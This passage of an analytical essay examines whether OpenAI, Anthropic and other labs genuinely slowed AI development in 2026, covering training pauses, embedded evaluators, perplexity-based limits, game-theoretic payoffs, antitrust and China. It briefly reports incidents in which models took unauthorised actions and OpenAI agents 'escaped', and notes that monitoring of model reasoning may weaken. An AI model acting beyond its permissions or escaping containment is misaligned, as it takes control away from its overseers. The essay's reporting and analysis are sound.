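OpenAI at least partly kept a promise that hurt it, without waiting for rivals to do the same. That counts against the strictest structural view, in which no company can risk stopping alone. The pause was short, though, and smaller training runs continued. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public on September 3, less than four weeks after deciding that the model might be dangerous enough to count as Critical. That month Artificial Analysis still had OpenAI tied with Anthropic at the top of its index, so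 the pause didn't visibly lower its ranking.

### "The only way to remain at the frontier"

Three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in the essay *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that no company had solved monitoring and alignment (getting an AI system to do what people intend) well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common, and he called racing at all costs "absurd". But he also wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, because this was "the only way to remain at the frontier". He added that he didn't think speeding up was the right choice for researchers collectively.

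Pachocki's statement is what someone in a prisoner's dilemma would write, since he recommends one thing for everybody and does another himself. The admission is unusually good evidence for the structural view because it is awkward for OpenAI. But Pachocki assumes that OpenAI must stay at the frontier. He wrote that in about 2017 the company had sought far more computing power partly to "influence the impacts of AGI". Leaders who race for the sake of safety make the same argument.

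Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger said he believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. His fears were similar to Coxon's, but he kept his job.

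Fortune (2026) reported that both companies had by then taken steps to pause some training while they investigated incidents in which their models took unauthorised actions. Both were reportedly also working on more powerful models. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model stronger than Astra had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

### Agreement within a day

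Amodei published his call for a slower pace on September 12. According to Martin, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within 24 hours. They included Altman and Musk, who had spent the spring fighting each other in court. Their hostility didn't stop them from endorsing the same idea, but agreeing in public is much easier than relying on each other.

Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and finally their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. He also said the company didn't need to wait for new laws to act on safety.

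The US government was less keen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said that America couldn't pause because "the Chinese won't pause". Two days after Amodei's essay, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. His position had softened by November, when Reuters reported that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave America far behind China. Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated industry-wide steps similar to his evaluators, and that the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Because the accord didn't require those steps, it did little to change what a company gains by racing.

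The administration had shown that it could hold companies back. According to Nolan, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in the summer to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But each restriction applied only to one company's releases, and neither stopped anyone from training the next model.

Two weeks after the leaders' agreement, OpenAI paused some of its training again. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that more agents had broken out the previous weekend, despite the improvements made after the Hugging Face attack. The escape is enough to explain this pause, which would probably have happened without the agreement.

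### What the companies gave up

| Step | Cost to the company | Effect on speed | Another reason to take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Delayed research and extra monitoring | At least two weeks for some training | Its own rules called for a pause |
| OpenAI's postponed share offering | Later access to public investors' money | None directly | A bad time to face investors, after the break-in |
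| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders see secrets and may publish criticism | None directly | Reassures customers and governments |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks | Two or three days | Protects its models from theft |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Later use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | Two to four weeks, if kept up | Practice for a law it wants |

The estimates of how much Anthropic's two steps delay dangerous or highly automated AI are medians from Lifland's group. No comparable estimate exists for OpenAI's pauses.

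Anthropic's delay is the most interesting of these steps because no accident forced it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to secure its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve its alignment work. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said he would extend the delay if necessary.

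His comparison depends on six weeks of pretraining being worth six weeks of progress, which they probably aren't. Anthropic's own figures show that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, yet their scores on the company's capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. A company can therefore keep improving its models through reinforcement learning while it delays a pretraining run, which helps explain why Lifland's estimate is so low. Anthropic may have picked a kind of slowdown that wouldn't set it back much, though a leader who only wanted publicity wouldn't need to delay any actual work.

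Postponing its share offering was a sacrifice for OpenAI, but it took nothing away from research. The delay may have spared the company some pressure from public shareholders, which would make slowing down easier later. Anthropic went ahead with its own offering in November.

Google's leaders endorsed the slowdown in September, and Google then released four models in seven weeks. It must have begun work on some of them before then, and launching a finished model isn't the same as training a new one. Still, its release schedule shows no sign of restraint.

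Google was also behind, and a slowdown is worth less to a company that would be stuck in third place. Suppose the trailing company in the assurance game gets only 2.5 when both slow down, instead of 4. It still gets 3 if it races while the leader slows. If the leader races, the trailing company gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing. It therefore does better by racing whatever the leader does, even if it trusts the leader completely. So a pause that the front-runners sincerely want can fail because a company with less to lose from continuing keeps racing, which gives the front-runners reason to continue as well.

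### A limit measured in perplexity

In November, OpenAI suggested a way to define "slow down" precisely enough for an agreement. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki wanted shared limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

After pretraining, a model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/4 has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to 1/2, the loss falls to 0.69 and the perplexity to 2. Lower values mean better predictions, so a limit would be a floor that companies agree not to go below.

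Altman and Brockman turned this into a proposal on November 30. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI mainly monitors its models by reading the reasoning they write out before they answer, and Pachocki had warned in September that the company could rely on this method less and less.

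Altman and Brockman also wrote that cautious companies need shared rules so that they aren't left behind. But they didn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or propose a penalty for breaking the rules, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Without those details, nobody can break the agreement, so endorsing it commits a company to very little.

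Anthropic's chief science officer answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He thanked Pachocki, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to using loss as a limit. The table gives some of his figures for OpenAI's models, as listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
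|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Kaplan's first objection is that loss doesn't capture anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but are 15.5 points apart in capability. If companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, they could not have built GPT-4.5 but could still have built o3, which is more capable. Kaplan also thinks companies could shift the number by changing how they train or test a model. Companies measure loss on their own code, so only the trends are comparable, not the figures. Finally, a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make progress.

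In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved about half as fast over time as the best models. If the same held for the leading companies, a year's worth of progress would take about 1.9 years under a fixed limit, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 2.9 years. Ivanov doubts that the result would apply exactly to those companies, because they would put more effort into methods the limit didn't cover.

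Even so, a limit that roughly halved the speed of progress would do far more than a six-week delay. It might also work better than a cap on computing power. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who argues that much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently, which a cap would not limit. Lifland's group disagrees and favours capping the computing power that companies use for AI research.

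The exchange between Pachocki and Kaplan is some of the better evidence of goodwill between OpenAI and Anthropic. Pachocki acknowledged that his figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, and Anthropic responded with its own figures within two weeks. But the exchange also showed that the companies don't yet agree on what to measure, and they would need to even if both wanted to slow down.

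### When checking helps

If distrust keeps the companies racing, reliable checking should have a large effect. A leader in the assurance game will race if they see only a 60% chance that the rival will slow down. If inspectors raise that estimate to 90%, slowing down is worth 3.6 and racing 2.9, so the leader slows down without any threat of a penalty.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the same improvement in trust doesn't make slowing the better choice. Even with a 90% chance that the rival slows, slowing is worth 3.6 and racing 4.7. Checking can still help if the companies agree that each will resume racing as soon as it catches the other cheating. Let q be the chance that inspectors catch a cheat before it has gained anything. A company that cheats gets 5 if it escapes notice and 2 if it doesn't, for an average of 5 − 3q. Keeping the agreement is worth 4, so it is the better choice only if q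 is above 1/3. Checking therefore has to be fast as well as honest, and each company has to believe that its rival would resume racing.

Amodei described embedded evaluators as the key step for making promises verifiable, and some evaluators have started work. Anthropic announced in October that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, including METR, and kept the right to remove confidential information and ask for publication delays.

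METR now had people working with both companies, so leaders who mainly distrusted each other could have used it to help check a conditional promise, such as each company delaying its next large training run if the other did. By early December they hadn't announced such a promise. This fits the structural view slightly better than the psychological one, but the evaluators had been there for only a few weeks. They also have a broader job, which includes checking safety practices and reporting incidents, and they can't confirm what a company is doing if it hasn't given them access.

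The spread of evaluators is good evidence for part of the "race to the top". Anthropic adopted the practice, and OpenAI publicly credited the idea and then followed within about two months. Like earlier safety practices, it was visible and affordable, and it didn't require either company to slow down.

### What competition law allows

Companies that wanted a joint pause would also have to worry about being sued. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements against the harm, but they condemn some kinds outright, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead explains that a joint pause looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

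The legal risk of a pause depends on how the companies arrange it. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and the others then stop work on similar models. The legal risk is small if each company decides for itself under public pressure, much larger if they sign a formal agreement, and somewhere in between if each signs a separate contract with the same auditor.

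The commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties for cheating that would make a pause trustworthy are also what a court would look for as proof of an illegal agreement. The companies also couldn't count on a safety defence. In an earlier case, engineers argued that competing on price would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the law. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) suggests that judges might be more lenient with AI companies because the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But companies would still risk years of litigation and triple damages, and Felstead argues that this risk can deter them even from cooperation that is clearly beneficial.

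Antitrust law is therefore an obstacle to a joint pause, and would be even if every leader trusted the others. But it doesn't justify doing nothing, because a company may slow down alone and say publicly that it hopes others will follow. Altman conceded that OpenAI didn't need an antitrust exemption before acting on safety. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as one that companies could adopt individually, which may make it easier to defend than a signed agreement.

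If Congress required developers to stop at certain thresholds, most of the legal problem would disappear, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring with each other. Amodei's November proposals go in this direction. He wants the government to be able to block dangerous training runs as well as releases, and he suggests requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. Lifland's group estimates that this wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Those delays are far longer than Anthropic's voluntary steps would achieve, and Anthropic would lose less ground to its American rivals because they would have to wait too.

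### China and everyone outside the agreement

A promise among American companies wouldn't bind Moonshot or DeepSeek in China. Anthropic's research head Marina Favaro and cofounder Jack Clark argued in June that a meaningful pause would need several major developers in different countries to act under common rules. DigiconAsia reported them as saying that even well-meant restraint between America and China could break down if one side feared falling behind.

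How much this matters depends on how long the slowdown lasts. Amodei thinks going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little of America's advantage, and that slowing down enough to gain a year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He would also keep restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, much longer than America's lead. His group would have American companies pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, and then negotiate. If that failed and China raced ahead, the companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

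Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. He thinks the easiest would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Such a ban would also do the least to slow the race. He thinks testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on self-improving AI would be hardest.

Loss of market share would also limit how long a pause could last. Zhang and colleagues estimate that large companies that stopped together would lose market share about a quarter as fast as one that stopped alone, but that their losses would keep growing for as long as companies outside the agreement carried on.

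### Good rules or good publicity

Critics of the July statement accused the signers of virtue signalling and seeking rules that would protect them from competitors, according to The AI Daily Brief. They also asked why the industry would need Washington's help to stop work it could stop on its own.

Slowing down together could even be profitable. In Zhang and colleagues' model of release dates, companies that colluded would release fewer AI models and earn more. That gives courts a reason to distrust agreements between competitors, and Felstead warns that any exemption for safety must not become a cover for ordinary collusion. Anthropic also published its November essay less than two weeks after its stock market debut, when looking responsible was to its advantage.

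Lobbying is the most damaging evidence. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and critic of the industry, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat plans for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. If he is right, OpenAI welcomed assessors whose access it could negotiate but opposed audits it couldn't refuse, as the sceptical view predicts. OpenAI may have had reasonable objections to those particular bills, and it says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, such as a formal policy for reporting serious incidents.

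Some evidence points the other way. AI shares fell in the week after the September announcements, so the calls for restraint weren't a reliable way to please investors. Companies seeking weak rules would usually want a federal law that overrides stricter state laws and protects them from lawsuits. Amodei instead wrote, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes with approval, that states should be free to go further in most areas and that complying with the new law shouldn't shield a company from liability. But Anthropic had earlier been involved with a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law, so its lobbying once Congress starts writing a bill will be better evidence than his essay.
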